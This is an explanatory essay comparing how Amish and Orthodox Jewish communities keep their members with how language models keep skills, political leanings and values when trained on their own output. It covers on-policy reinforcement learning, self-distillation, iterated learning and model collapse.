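| Work on a farm or in a shop at home | Colleagues |
| Baptism as an adult | Whether they have promised to obey the Ordnung |
| Shunning of members who break that promise | The cost of leaving, and members' contact with leavers |

The Hutterites, who are Anabaptists like the Amish, live in communes that feed, clothe and educate the children. Ericksen, Ericksen and Hostetler (1980), in *The Cultivation of the Soil as a Moral Directive*, note that these communes use modern farm machinery but are isolated on the Great Plains, so distance helps separate them from outsiders, as limits on technology do for the Amish. Haredi (strictly Orthodox) Jews mostly live in cities, where neighbours can watch each other. Belfon (2020), in *Leaving Orthodox Judaism*, interviewed people in the Toronto area who had left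 Haredi and other Orthodox communities. One woman recalled buying a blonde wig at 16 or 17 so that nobody would recognise her shopping on the Sabbath.

These practices occur together, so it is hard to tell which matter most. *Leaving the Amish* (McConnell, 2020) describes a 1994 study by Thomas Meyers in northern Indiana, in which Amish children who went to public schools were twice as likely to leave the Amish as those who went to Amish schools. Children who lived near towns were also more likely to leave. But parents choose the school and the house, and those who choose a public school may be less strict in other ways.

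The evidence on work is mixed. Ericksen and colleagues interviewed Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, in 1976. Among fathers who were still farming, 2 per cent of their grown children had left the Amish, compared with 13 per cent for other fathers. Ericksen's team argued that farmers could afford to set their children up on farms. But many of the other fathers were retired farmers, so the comparison isn't really between farm work and factory work.

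In the Geauga settlement in north-east Ohio, by contrast, Greksa and Korbin's *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* (2002) found that at least one child had left in 15 per cent of farming families, compared with 13 per cent of families whose father worked in a factory or lumber yard, often beside people who weren't Amish. Contact alone may matter less than friendship. Amish America's *Why do Amish people leave their communities?* describes early interviews suggesting that close friendships with non-Amish colleagues played a larger part in leaving than dealings with non-Amish customers did.

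### Parents first, then everyone else

The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier modelled how parents and communities together pass on a trait, such as a religion. Parents try to pass on their own trait and succeed with probability d. If they fail, the child copies a role model from outside the family, who belongs to the parents' group with probability c. The chance that the child ends up in the group is therefore

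retention = d + (1 − d)c

Suppose parents succeed half the time (d = 0.5). If nearly all the available role models are outsiders, c is close to 0 and about 50 per cent of children stay. If nine in ten are insiders, 95 per cent stay, because most of the children whose parents fail pick up the community's values from other members. Without the community's help, parents would have to succeed 95 per cent of the time to get the same result.

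In the full model, parents also decide how much effort to put into passing on their values. Those surrounded by outsiders have more reason to try, since nobody else will teach their children those values. A community can therefore become less isolated without losing many more children, if parents compensate by trying harder.

The chance of leaving is (1 − d)(1 − c), so a retention rate alone can't show whether parents or neighbours deserve the credit.

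### How many leave?

Many Amish settlements publish directories that list each household and what became of its children. Greksa and Korbin used the 1993 Geauga directory, which covered 3,768 adult children from 674 families. The table combines their figures for men and women, who left at similar rates.

| Born | Adult children | No longer Amish |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–37 | 181 | 31% |
| 1938–47 | 467 | 17% |
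| 1948–57 | 785 | 11% |
| 1958–67 | 1,036 | 5% |

These figures have weaknesses. About 29 per cent of the people counted as leavers had no status in the directory, and some of them may have been Amish elsewhere. The youngest group were 25 to 35 in 1993. Greksa and Korbin think most people who leave do so by that age, but Ericksen and colleagues concluded that people in Lancaster typically left after marrying and starting to have children. The youngest group's 5 per cent may therefore have risen later, though probably not close to 31. Greksa and Korbin also cite a fall in the share who left the Elkhart–LaGrange settlement in Indiana, from about 18 to 5 per cent between 1920 and 1969.

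There had been no such fall in Lancaster. Ericksen and colleagues traced 2,138 people with Amish parents through the genealogy of one eighteenth-century settler, Christian Fisher. Of those born before 1880, 28 per cent left the Amish, compared with 18 per cent of those born in the 1910s and 24 per cent of those born in the 1930s. The researchers expected losses to keep growing as farmland became scarce.

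Across the Amish as a whole, roughly 85 per cent of people born Amish remain Amish, according to the demographer Cory Anderson, who studied directories covering about 90 per cent of the Amish population. He told Penn State that even fewer seem to have left in recent years. Elizabethtown College also puts the figure at 85 per cent or more.

Even with a retention rate of 85 per cent, the Amish need large families to sustain their numbers. With two children per couple and no converts, they would shrink to 61 per cent of their size in three generations, whereas with five they would more than double in one. Converts make almost no difference. Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff found only 154 in nearly a century, many of whom later left, according to Amish America's *Study*. (They didn't count people who came from closely related churches.) Selection therefore happens almost entirely through people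 leaving, and the Amish don't owe their distinctive values to like-minded adults who choose to join.

Orthodox Jews in the United States show a similar pattern by age. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 83 per cent of adults under 30 who had grown up Orthodox were still Orthodox, compared with 22 per cent of those aged 65 or over. These figures include Modern Orthodox Jews, whose communities are much less closed than those of the Haredim, and the older people had had more time to leave.

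### Why did fewer Amish leave as their isolation weakened?

In Geauga, the share of household heads who farmed fell from 31 per cent in 1973 to 17 per cent in 1993, while more and more men took jobs away from home. If outside contact draws young people away, more of them should have left.

Perhaps c rose for teenagers even as it fell for working adults. In the Bisin and Verdier model with d fixed at 0.5, c would have to rise from 0.38 to 0.90 for the share who leave to fall from 31 to 5 per cent. McConnell reports that Donald Kraybill, Karen Johnson-Weiner and Steven Nolt link higher retention to the growth of Amish schools and the end of the military draft, both of which kept adolescents closer to home. They add that small businesses let young people earn a good living without farming or leaving.

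The outside world also became less appealing, or at least less familiar. In *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish*, Hickey (2011) argues that mainstream America moved further from Amish morals while its jobs came to demand more education, so leaving became a bigger change. The model doesn't fully account for this explanation, because it assumes that children copy whoever is around them and never weigh the disadvantages of a choice.

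Better parenting could have had the same effect. If c had stayed at 0.38, d would have had to rise from 0.5 to 0.92. It isn't obvious why parents would have improved so much in thirty years, and the most exemplary parents don't seem to do much better than others. Nineteen per cent of the families of Geauga's ministers and other church leaders had at least one child who had left, compared with 23 per cent of other families. That difference could easily be due to chance.

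Still, families differ in how many children leave. In Geauga, the second child left 24.5 per cent of the time when the eldest had left, compared with 6.1 per cent when the eldest had stayed. Of the families that lost any children, 15 per cent lost four or more, and these families accounted for 37 per cent of all leavers. Greksa and Korbin suspect that something in the home leads children to leave, but an older sister who has left is also a role model who knows how to get a driving licence and a flat.

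Siblings share genes too. If people inherit some of their tendency to leave, each generation of departures should make the next generation more likely to stay. Suppose the tendency to leave is 44 per cent heritable, like religiousness in the Minnesota twins, and the 31 per cent with the strongest tendency leave. By the standard formula for selective breeding, about 24 per cent of the next generation would leave. The actual rate fell to 5 per cent in about one generation, so genetic filtering can't account for most of the drop.

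Family ties within a congregation may also help it keep its members. *Congregational Cohesion, Retention, and the Consequences of Size Reduction* (Stein, Corcoran and colleagues, 2020) used directories to map these ties in one Old Order church over time. The church kept more of its members when they were more closely related. Larger congregations were less cohesive, but splitting one up could also reduce cohesion if it removed the people who connected many families. These results come from a single church, and someone who leaves a congregation may only be moving to another Amish one.

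### Do strict rules hold people?

Stricter Amish groups keep a larger share of their children. Hickey reports Charles Hurst and David McConnell's figures for Ohio in 2005: the Andy Weaver Amish kept 97 per cent, the less strict Old Order 86 per cent and the New Order, the most permissive of the three, 60 per cent. McConnell's own chapter cites leaving rates for Holmes County, Ohio, that imply the same retention for the Andy Weaver Amish and the New Order but 75 per cent for the Old Order, which still places it between the other two.

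Amish people themselves judge a congregation's strictness by how it shuns, how far it keeps apart from the world and which technology it allows, as Petrovich (2017) explains in *More Than Forty Amish Affiliations?* The Andy Weaver Amish have held out against bicycles, power lawnmowers and rented freezers, according to Amish America's *Who are the Andy Weaver Amish?*

In *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994), the economist Laurence Iannaccone argued that demanding religions flourish because their demands deter half-hearted members. Much of what people get from a church, such as good singing, shared conviction and help in a crisis, comes from the other members. Half-hearted members take these benefits and contribute little. A church can't directly observe how committed people are, but it can require things that only committed people will put up with, such as wearing odd clothes or not drinking.

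For example, suppose membership is worth 3 to a half-hearted member and 10 to a devoted one. The church then introduces an annoying dress code, which lowers the value of membership by 4 for everyone. The half-hearted members leave, and the church becomes livelier without them. Membership is now worth 15 to those who remain, or 11 after subtracting the burden of the dress code, so they are better off even though the clothes are useless in themselves. Burdensome rules also make outside pastimes harder to enjoy, so members put more time into the church. If the rules become too burdensome, the devoted members leave too.

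In 2003, Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler used records of 83 nineteenth-century American communes to test whether communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer. Religious communes with more demands, such as giving up certain foods, possessions or contact with outsiders, did tend to last longer, but secular ones did not. Religious communes also outlasted secular ones that made similar demands, so sacrifice can't be the whole explanation. The correlation could also arise because communes that survived for decades had more time to accumulate rules.

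Iannaccone's screening argument fits the Amish only partly. The stricter Andy Weaver Amish lose far fewer of their children than the New Order, but they should lose more if strict rules worked mainly by driving out the half-hearted. Most of these children were born into the group and never compared it with other churches before joining. For them, the rules seem to work more by making outside life unfamiliar and leaving difficult. Hickey adds that strict groups teach their young people that leaving leads to hell, whereas children from milder groups can move to a less demanding church, sometimes with their family's tacit approval.

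Parents also sort themselves between groups. Greksa and Korbin note that some Amish families move to another settlement because they want a stricter or looser Ordnung. If the most committed parents gather in the strictest groups, those groups will keep more of their children even if the rules have no effect. The 37-point gap between the Andy Weaver and New Order Amish is probably too large for sorting alone to explain, but nobody has measured how much of it comes from differences between the parents.

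The timing of a group's pressure may matter as much as its strength. From about 16, Amish teenagers have a period of looser supervision called rumspringa ("running around"), and those who leave before baptism usually avoid shunning. Hickey contrasts this with nineteenth-century Quakers, who were members from birth and could be expelled for youthful misbehaviour. Those expelled often kept their friends and family, so they found they had lost little.

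### What departures hide

Studies of a community usually miss the people who have left it, which makes its members' values look more stable than they are. Suppose 100 children grow up in a strict church, and 80 of them still hold its values at age 40. Of the 20 who don't, 15 have left the church. A survey of its members at that age would reach 85 people and find that 80 of them, or 94 per cent, had kept its values. That is 14 points higher than the rate for all 100 children, because the survey misses the 15 who left.

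Departures can also affect those who stay. Had they stayed, the 15 who left might have raised doubts in others, married members or voted to relax the rules. Ericksen and colleagues think leaving probably strengthened the Lancaster Amish because economically marginal families were the most likely to go, so more of the community's income stayed inside it.

But people who leave a church don't necessarily give up its values. Most people who left the Lancaster Amish joined a milder Amish-Mennonite church. Of the 38 grown children in the survey who had left, 34 per cent saw their mothers at least once a week, compared with 41 per cent of those who were still Amish. After adjusting for age and distance, those who had left visited at least as often as those who had stayed. Ericksen and colleagues inferred that shunning mattered little in these families, though some of those who left may never have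 been baptized and so not subject to shunning.

Everyone Belfon interviewed still called themselves Jewish. Most no longer kept the dietary laws, yet many couldn't bring themselves to eat pork or shellfish. One said he still wanted to belong a little to his parents' community. They kept at least some of what they had learned, even without the neighbours who used to enforce it.

Staying in a community doesn't prove belief either. One of Belfon's interviewees, who had left and later returned to observance, still ate in non-kosher restaurants when he was confident no Orthodox acquaintance would see him. Retention rates measure public behavior, and doubters in a strict community have good reason to conform, so the Amish figures are a poor measure of values.

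### Did the children choose?

In the late 1960s, Wisconsin required children to attend school until age 16. Jonas Yoder and two other fathers, one Old Order Amish and the other a conservative Amish Mennonite, refused to send their children after eighth grade. The Supreme Court sided with them in 1972, by 6 votes to 1 according to Teaching American History's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that high school would expose Amish children to worldly influences at a formative age and so endanger their community's way of life. The Court thus treated control over adolescents' experience as part of the parents' freedom of religion.

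The ruling can't have started the fall in departures from Geauga. People born between 1938 and 1947 were already in their mid-twenties or older at the time of the ruling, and they had left at little more than half the rate of those born ten years earlier. The group born between 1958 and 1967 were the first to reach high-school age after the ruling, and they had the lowest departure rate. But the draft ended at almost the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

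Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because the case also concerned the children's own interests. Foster (2009), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*, reports that three of his colleagues explicitly disagreed with him. Raley (2011), in *Yoder Revisited*, argues that courts should overturn the decision because it has denied tens of thousands of people a high-school education. Bontrager (2022), in *The Ramifications of Wisconsin v. Yoder*, describes escaping from her Amish home in the middle of the night at 15 because she wanted to go to high school. At the hearing that followed, the ruling was the reason she had to live independently if she wanted more schooling.

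An eighth-grade education makes it harder to say that people stay by choice. According to McConnell's summary, Kraybill argues that upbringing steers Amish teenagers so firmly towards baptism that they have only "the illusion of choice", and that they are more obedient later because they feel they chose. Leaving can also mean losing one's family. Some former members describe physical and sexual abuse, and one of Belfon's interviewees said he began to leave Haredi life as a child because teachers constantly beat the pupils. People who agree to interviews or write memoirs may have had worse experiences than other leavers, but we can't tell from a retention rate how many of those who stayed had similar experiences.

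The Amish answer that baptism counts only if an adult chooses it, and that about 15 per cent of their young people choose not to be baptised. Outside the most conservative groups, they judge someone who leaves before baptism much less harshly than someone who breaks a baptismal vow. They also deny that their schools fail. In *Old Order Amish Education*, Johnson-Weiner (2015) finds that the most traditional communities are interested in judging their schools only by their own standards. A school that prepares children for farming, housekeeping and church does what these parents want. This is a better answer to the charge of poor teaching than to Bontrager, who wanted a different life.

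Many Amish communities now use school more to shape how children deal with outsiders than to isolate them, Johnson-Weiner adds. Some communities don't isolate their children much. According to Tablet magazine, every pupil at Mount Hope Elementary, a public school in Ohio, was Amish in 2015, and the school had electronic whiteboards and a tablet for every six children.

Amish rules change too. Factory work, which now supports many Geauga families, was once grounds for excommunication there. A century ago there were only a few Amish groups. Kraybill and his colleagues now count more than 40, though Petrovich thinks they divide the groups too finely and recognises six major ones and a handful of outliers.

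A congregation's Ordnung changes with its beliefs, so once the congregation accepts factory jobs or telephones, its children grow up seeing them as normal. Two congregations that began with the same rules can become too different to share a minister, even if both keep nearly all their children. The algebraic model of the value loop predicts this kind of drift when surroundings match people almost perfectly.

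## How do AI systems train on their own data, and why does it change them less?

Amish parents and churches control much of what children see and hear before they can choose for themselves. AI developers have similar control over a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, because they decide what text it learns from. But increasingly, the model itself writes some of that text.

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, and it writes by picking one after another. In pretraining, developers first adjust the parameters until the model is good at predicting a vast collection of existing text. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers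 then use reinforcement learning or a related method to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

A model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to its possible answers. Training data is on-policy if it comes from the current version of the model being trained. Answers from people or other models are off-policy. Strictly, answers the model gave before its latest update are off-policy too.

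### Who chooses, writes and scores

Developers use a model's own output in several ways. The first row of the table gives ordinary supervised fine-tuning for comparison.

| Method | Who chooses the prompts | Who writes the answers | Who scores them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on outside examples | Developers | People or another model | Nobody, since the model simply copies them |
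| Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts | Developers | The model | A checking program, or a model that predicts people's preferences |
| Self-distillation | Developers | The model | The same model, after seeing a good answer or outside feedback |
| Feedback based on written principles | Developers | The model | A model that applies principles from people |
| Self-invented tasks | The model | The model | Often a program that runs or checks the answer |
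| Replay of old skills | Developers, or the model choosing from their list | An earlier copy of the model | Usually nobody |

The model rarely controls all three steps. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as self-improving if it runs without continuous human supervision, even when it relies on outside checkers or teachers. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and a model also judges which of two answers follows the principles better. People write the principles, so their values influence the scoring. A model might also write its own programming puzzle and attempt it, but it doesn't control whether its code runs.

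Scoring matters because training a model on its own unscored output barely changes it. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent. A large sample of its answers will contain A, B and C in about the same proportions, so training on the whole sample leaves those proportions unchanged, apart from sampling errors that can build up over many rounds. This corresponds to s = 1 in the algebraic model of the value loop, where surroundings match the person exactly and exert no pull.

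### Learning a new skill without losing old ones

Training a neural network on something new often makes it worse at things it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning cause in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 language model on maths problems, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. In reinforcement learning, each of the model's own attempts scored 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. In supervised fine-tuning on maths and chemistry, the example answers came from two other models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o.

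To measure forgetting, the researchers tested the language models on unrelated abilities such as common sense, general knowledge and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. Training settings affect both learning and forgetting, so they trained dozens of models with each method and compared those that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left the earlier abilities nearly unchanged. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning lost some of those abilities in reaching the same accuracy, and the loss was greatest when the new task was maths.

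In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found much the same with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks, then tested it on the other two tasks as well as on harder maths and two sets of safety questions. The table gives the change, in percentage points, on the task the model was trained on, followed by the average change on the other tests. The outside examples came from a larger Llama model.

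| New task | Llama 8B, outside examples | Llama 8B, own attempts | Qwen 7B, outside examples | Qwen 7B, own attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +18.4 / −3.4 | +24.2 / −5.6 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +9.4 / −14.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 / −36.4 | +60.4 / +0.5 | +10.4 / −29.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways: it trains on the model's own answers, and it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested these differences separately. A method that used only the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as full reinforcement learning, while one that used right and wrong answers from other sources caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. The reduced forgetting therefore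 seems to come from training on the model's own answers, known as on-policy data.

### How far each kind of data moves a model

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far training has moved a policy. For each possible answer, divide its new probability by its old one and take the natural logarithm. Then average the logarithms, weighting each by the answer's new probability:

KL(new ‖ old) = sum of new probability × ln(new probability / old probability)

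The result is in units called nats, and it is 0 if nothing has changed. Suppose A and B in the earlier example are correct and C is wrong.

| Training | A | B | C | Distance from the old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| The model keeps only its own correct answers | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.105 nats |
| It copies a teacher who always says A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 nats |
| It copies a teacher who always says B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.20 nats |

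A model that keeps only its own correct answers still prefers A to B by two to one. Both probabilities rise by a factor of 1/0.9, so the distance from the old model is ln(1/0.9), or 0.105. A model that copies the teacher who always says B is just as correct, but it gives up the answer it used to prefer, and the distance is ln(1/0.3), or 1.20. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that no always-correct policy is closer to the old one than the policy that keeps the model's own correct answers. They also prove that, under idealised conditions that real neural networks don't fully meet, reinforcement learning ends at the closest correct policy the model can represent.

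They then tested whether distance predicts forgetting. They trained a small network to label handwritten digits as even or odd, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even one, and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. Distance explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in this network and 71 per cent in the language models. When they used supervised fine-tuning with the correct labels that would move the network least, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning preserves skills because its data moves the model less, not because of anything special in the algorithm.

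The best predictor was the distance measured in the other direction, weighted by the old probabilities. In the example, this distance is infinite because training has made an answer the model used to give impossible. If training instead leaves each discarded answer with a 1 per cent chance, the distance is 0.14 nats for the model's own correct answers and 2.33 nats for the teacher who says B, so the model's own answers still give the smaller distance.

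Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between distance and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. They also found that the training data has to be updated as the model changes. In one comparison, they collected correct answers from a small Llama model once, before training, and then trained it on them repeatedly. Even though the answers were its own, the model trained this way on general knowledge lost 34.6 points on other tests, compared with 28.9 when trained on outside examples and 0.3 with reinforcement learning. Collecting fresh answers before each pass through the data prevented most of the forgetting. One possible reason is that the old sample contained at most five answers to each question, and repeated training made the model copy those answers too closely.

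Even fresh on-policy data does not always prevent forgetting. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was very different from what the model already did.

### One model as both teacher and student

Reinforcement learning needs some way to score answers, which many tasks lack. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, instead use one model in two roles. The student gets only a question and writes an answer. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, also gets an expert's answer. At each point in the student's answer, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next word, and training moves the student's probabilities towards those.

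In a test with software tools, a Qwen model solved 42 per cent of problems alone and all of them when shown an expert's answer. Seeing the answer moved its policy 0.68 nats from the original, compared with 1.26 for a model trained to copy expert answers. In another experiment, a model that learned three skills in turn by self-distillation kept the earlier ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on each new skill damaged the previous one.

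The extra information can also be feedback on a failed attempt. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a program, receives an error message, and then reassesses each word it wrote. On competitive programming problems, this method reached 48.8 per cent accuracy, against 41.2 per cent for standard reinforcement learning. The model scores itself, but it couldn't produce the error message without running the program.

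The theoretical paper *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) offers proofs that self-distillation can preserve earlier solutions, while supervised fine-tuning overwrites those that conflict with the new examples. Fine-tuning leaves other knowledge intact, which may be why the damage varies so much between tasks.

However, a model can keep its old skills because it has learned little. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the method of Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues on four models. All four learned new tasks less well, on average, than with ordinary fine-tuning. After training on software tools, three kept more of their old skills. One of these, a Llama model, kept its average score on older tests at 66 per cent, but its score on the new task fell from 53 to 35 per cent.

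Zhu and colleagues got better results with a compromise, in which the teacher gives its probabilities for each next word in the expert's text instead of the student's. Models trained this way learned more than models given ordinary fine-tuning and, after the tool training, forgot slightly less. So a model's own word probabilities can help preserve its skills even when someone else wrote the text.

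### Rehearsing old skills

A model can also practise old skills while it learns a new one. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) tested this in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, using Qwen models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. "Self-preservation" here means keeping abilities, not avoiding shutdown. Before each model was trained on medical exam questions, a frozen copy of it wrote practice questions and answers for old skills, and the researchers mixed these into the medical training data. They measured retention as the share of previously correct answers that stayed correct, on tests not used in the practice.

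In one experiment, models had to choose two of four skills to practise. When the 4-billion-parameter model knew what it was about to learn, its choices gave 95.7 per cent retention, compared with 92.9 per cent for random choices and 96.0 per cent for practising all four. The smaller models chose no better than chance, and even the largest chose from a list that people had written. When practice replaced about a quarter of the new material, the worst loss on an old skill fell from 1.6 to 0.7 points, but the gain on the medical questions also fell, from 1.2 to 0.5.

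On-policy data changes with the model, much as the company people choose changes with their values. Rehearsal from a frozen copy keeps supplying the old answers however much the model changes, so the copy acts more like a fixed disposition.

### Do values last in the same way?

Nearly all of these results concern skills, so applying them to values is an inference. Chen and colleagues included safety questions, but averaged the results with those from tests of skill. A maths problem has a right answer, but what counts as a good answer to a question about immigration depends on the scorer. On-policy training changes a model less than copying a teacher does only when the scorer accepts more than one answer. If the scorer in the example accepted only C, the model would have to move 2.30 nats, the same distance as if it copied a teacher who always says C.

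Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Value Drifts*. They followed Llama and Qwen models through post-training, asking them 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. These stances on issues are closer to attitudes than to basic values. Supervised fine-tuning changed them quickly. One Llama model trained on chatbot conversations became much more neutral on immigration, mostly in the first tenth of training. Later training on standard datasets that pair a preferred answer with a rejected one changed stances much less, partly because the two answers usually took similar positions.

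Bhatia and colleagues then made pairs that clearly disagreed. Reinforcement learning with the PPO method still hardly changed the Llama model's stance on immigration, whichever side it rewarded. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the fixed pairs instead of new attempts by the model, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.53 when the training favoured support. Although PPO trains on the model's own attempts, Bhatia and colleagues attribute its small effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and stances moved further when they weakened that penalty. For skills, Chen and colleagues found that removing such a penalty mostly made no difference. Stances and skills may therefore persist for different reasons.

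The safety behaviour of Google's Gemini models also seems to come mainly from the earlier stages of training. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), a Google DeepMind team reports that versions of two Gemini models that had only gone through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning scored much like the released versions on safety tests. The team cautions against assuming the same of other companies' models.

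In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether further training could remove a political leaning. They used survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers, and trained 11 versions of a Llama model, with leanings that ranged from one extreme to the other. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mix of answers made all 11 even-handed. DPO on a balanced mix left most of each leaning in place. When the further training included reinforcement learning, no mix of answers could make some of the versions even-handed.

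Liu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can teach a model little when it gives the same answer every time. For example, if a model gives the other party's answer 1 per cent of the time and tries each question eight times, that answer will appear for only about 8 per cent of questions. On the rest, all eight attempts get the same score and the model learns nothing. A strong leaning can last because the model almost never produces the alternative. This can't be the only cause, though, since DPO also left leanings in place and doesn't depend on new attempts.

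Early training also affected how firmly a model held its political leaning. Liu and colleagues told models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer. Among models that leaned Democratic after two stages of training, the instruction reversed 39 per cent of answers if the first stage had left them neutral, but only 14 per cent if they had leaned Democratic from the start.

A model's political leanings can also spread through answers that have nothing to do with politics. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions in maths, common sense or general knowledge, then trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tried, the smaller models' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers'. If this also happens when a model learns from itself, training on its own maths answers could help maintain its political leanings,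 while training on another model's maths answers could bring in that model's leanings instead.

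## What happens to a model's values after many rounds of training on its own output?

A model trained on its own answers usually changes less than one trained on somebody else's. But developers can repeat the process, training each model on text the previous one wrote, and changes too small to notice in one round could add up over ten.

Suppose a model takes the traditional side on 60 of 100 test questions, and researchers repeat the test after each round of training. They could see any of three patterns.

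| Outcome | Score at the start and after each of four rounds | Equivalent in the value loop |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 60, 58, 61, 59, 60 | New text matches the model (s = 1) |
| Amplification | 60, 66, 73, 79, 85 | New text is more extreme than the model (s above 1) |
| Erosion | 60, 51, 44, 38, 33 | New text is less extreme than the model (s below 1) |

The patterns are harder to distinguish in real results, because chance alone typically moves a score of 60 on a 100-question test by about 5 points. Telling them apart takes several rounds of training and several separate runs.

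### How a chain of learners forgets its first belief

In 2007 Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish analysed iterated learning, in which each learner in a chain teaches the next. All the learners share a prior, the probability they give each belief before seeing any evidence. Each learner works out the probability of each belief given data from the previous learner, picks a belief at random according to those probabilities, and produces data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, further down the chain, the probability that a learner holds a belief approaches that belief's prior probability, whatever the first learner believed.

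For example, suppose there are two possible beliefs, A and B, and every learner's prior for A is 0.8. Each learner receives a single signal, which correctly indicates the teacher's belief 90 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the learner's probability for A is then

after a signal for A: (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.973

after a signal for B: (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.308

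The first learner is certain of B, so it sends a signal for A only 10 per cent of the time. The second learner therefore believes A with probability 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308, or 0.37. Repeating the calculation gives 0.57 for the third learner, 0.68 for the fourth and 0.74 for the fifth, and the probability keeps rising towards 0.8.

It stops there because as many chains switch from A to B as from B to A. Of 100 chains at that point, 80 have a learner who believes A and 20 have one who believes B. In the next generation, about 9 per cent of the 80 switch to B and 37 per cent of the 20 switch to A, which is between 7 and 8 chains each way.

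More evidence slows the process without changing where it ends. With three signals instead of one, the probability that the second learner believes A is only 0.11, and it takes ten generations to reach 0.61.

The theorem also depends on learners picking beliefs at random. Suppose they always pick the more probable belief, and signals are right only 75 per cent of the time. With a prior of 0.8 for A, A remains more probable even after a signal for B, so every learner after the first is certain to pick A. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* applied iterated learning to language models in 2024 and argued that repeated self-training strengthens the biases a model starts with.

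Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran such chains on GPT-4 without training it. In one task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and predicted how often the same coin would land heads in the next 100. Its prediction set the bias of the next coin. The chains began with coins that landed heads 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the time. After 12 steps, most had reached coins that nearly always landed the same way, much as chains of people do. On this account, the chains were settling at a prior that favours lopsided coins, though a chain that went from 70 per cent to nearly 100 would look like amplification if seen alone.

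When training does change the model, the theorem fits best if every round starts from the same original model. The original model's tendencies then act as the shared prior and, like a fixed disposition in the value loop, pull each generation back to the same point. If each round instead continues from the previous model, the starting point changes with the model, as in selection by current values, and the theorem no longer applies.

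### Ten generations of restarted models

Training models on their own output can also damage them, which researchers call model collapse. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) describes two causes that Shumailov and colleagues identified. A limited sample of text leaves out rare material, and a model can't perfectly reproduce even the text it is trained on. If an opinion appears in 1 per cent of a model's texts, a sample of 100 texts will miss it 37 per cent of the time, and the next model may never learn it.

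*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested whether iterated learning explains what a collapsing model loses. It used Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages and a fresh copy of the original model learned from them.

These results are about language rather than values. One score measured how consistently the Llama model used similar sentence structures for similar meanings. It rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept only 32 per cent of their original diversity, compared with 88 per cent for the most common quarter. Regular verb forms replaced irregular ones, so "wrung" became "wringed".

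Filtering changed the result only when it selected for quality. A larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it contradicted itself and whether a summary preserved its meaning. Training on the best 70 per cent kept the structure score at 0.48 after ten generations, compared with 0.33 for a random 70 per cent, which was about the same as no filter. The quality filter protected some features more than others. The use of irregular verb forms still fell by 15 per cent with the filter, compared with 43 per cent without it. A filter that selects for one good quality may therefore do little to preserve another, and the same could be true of values.

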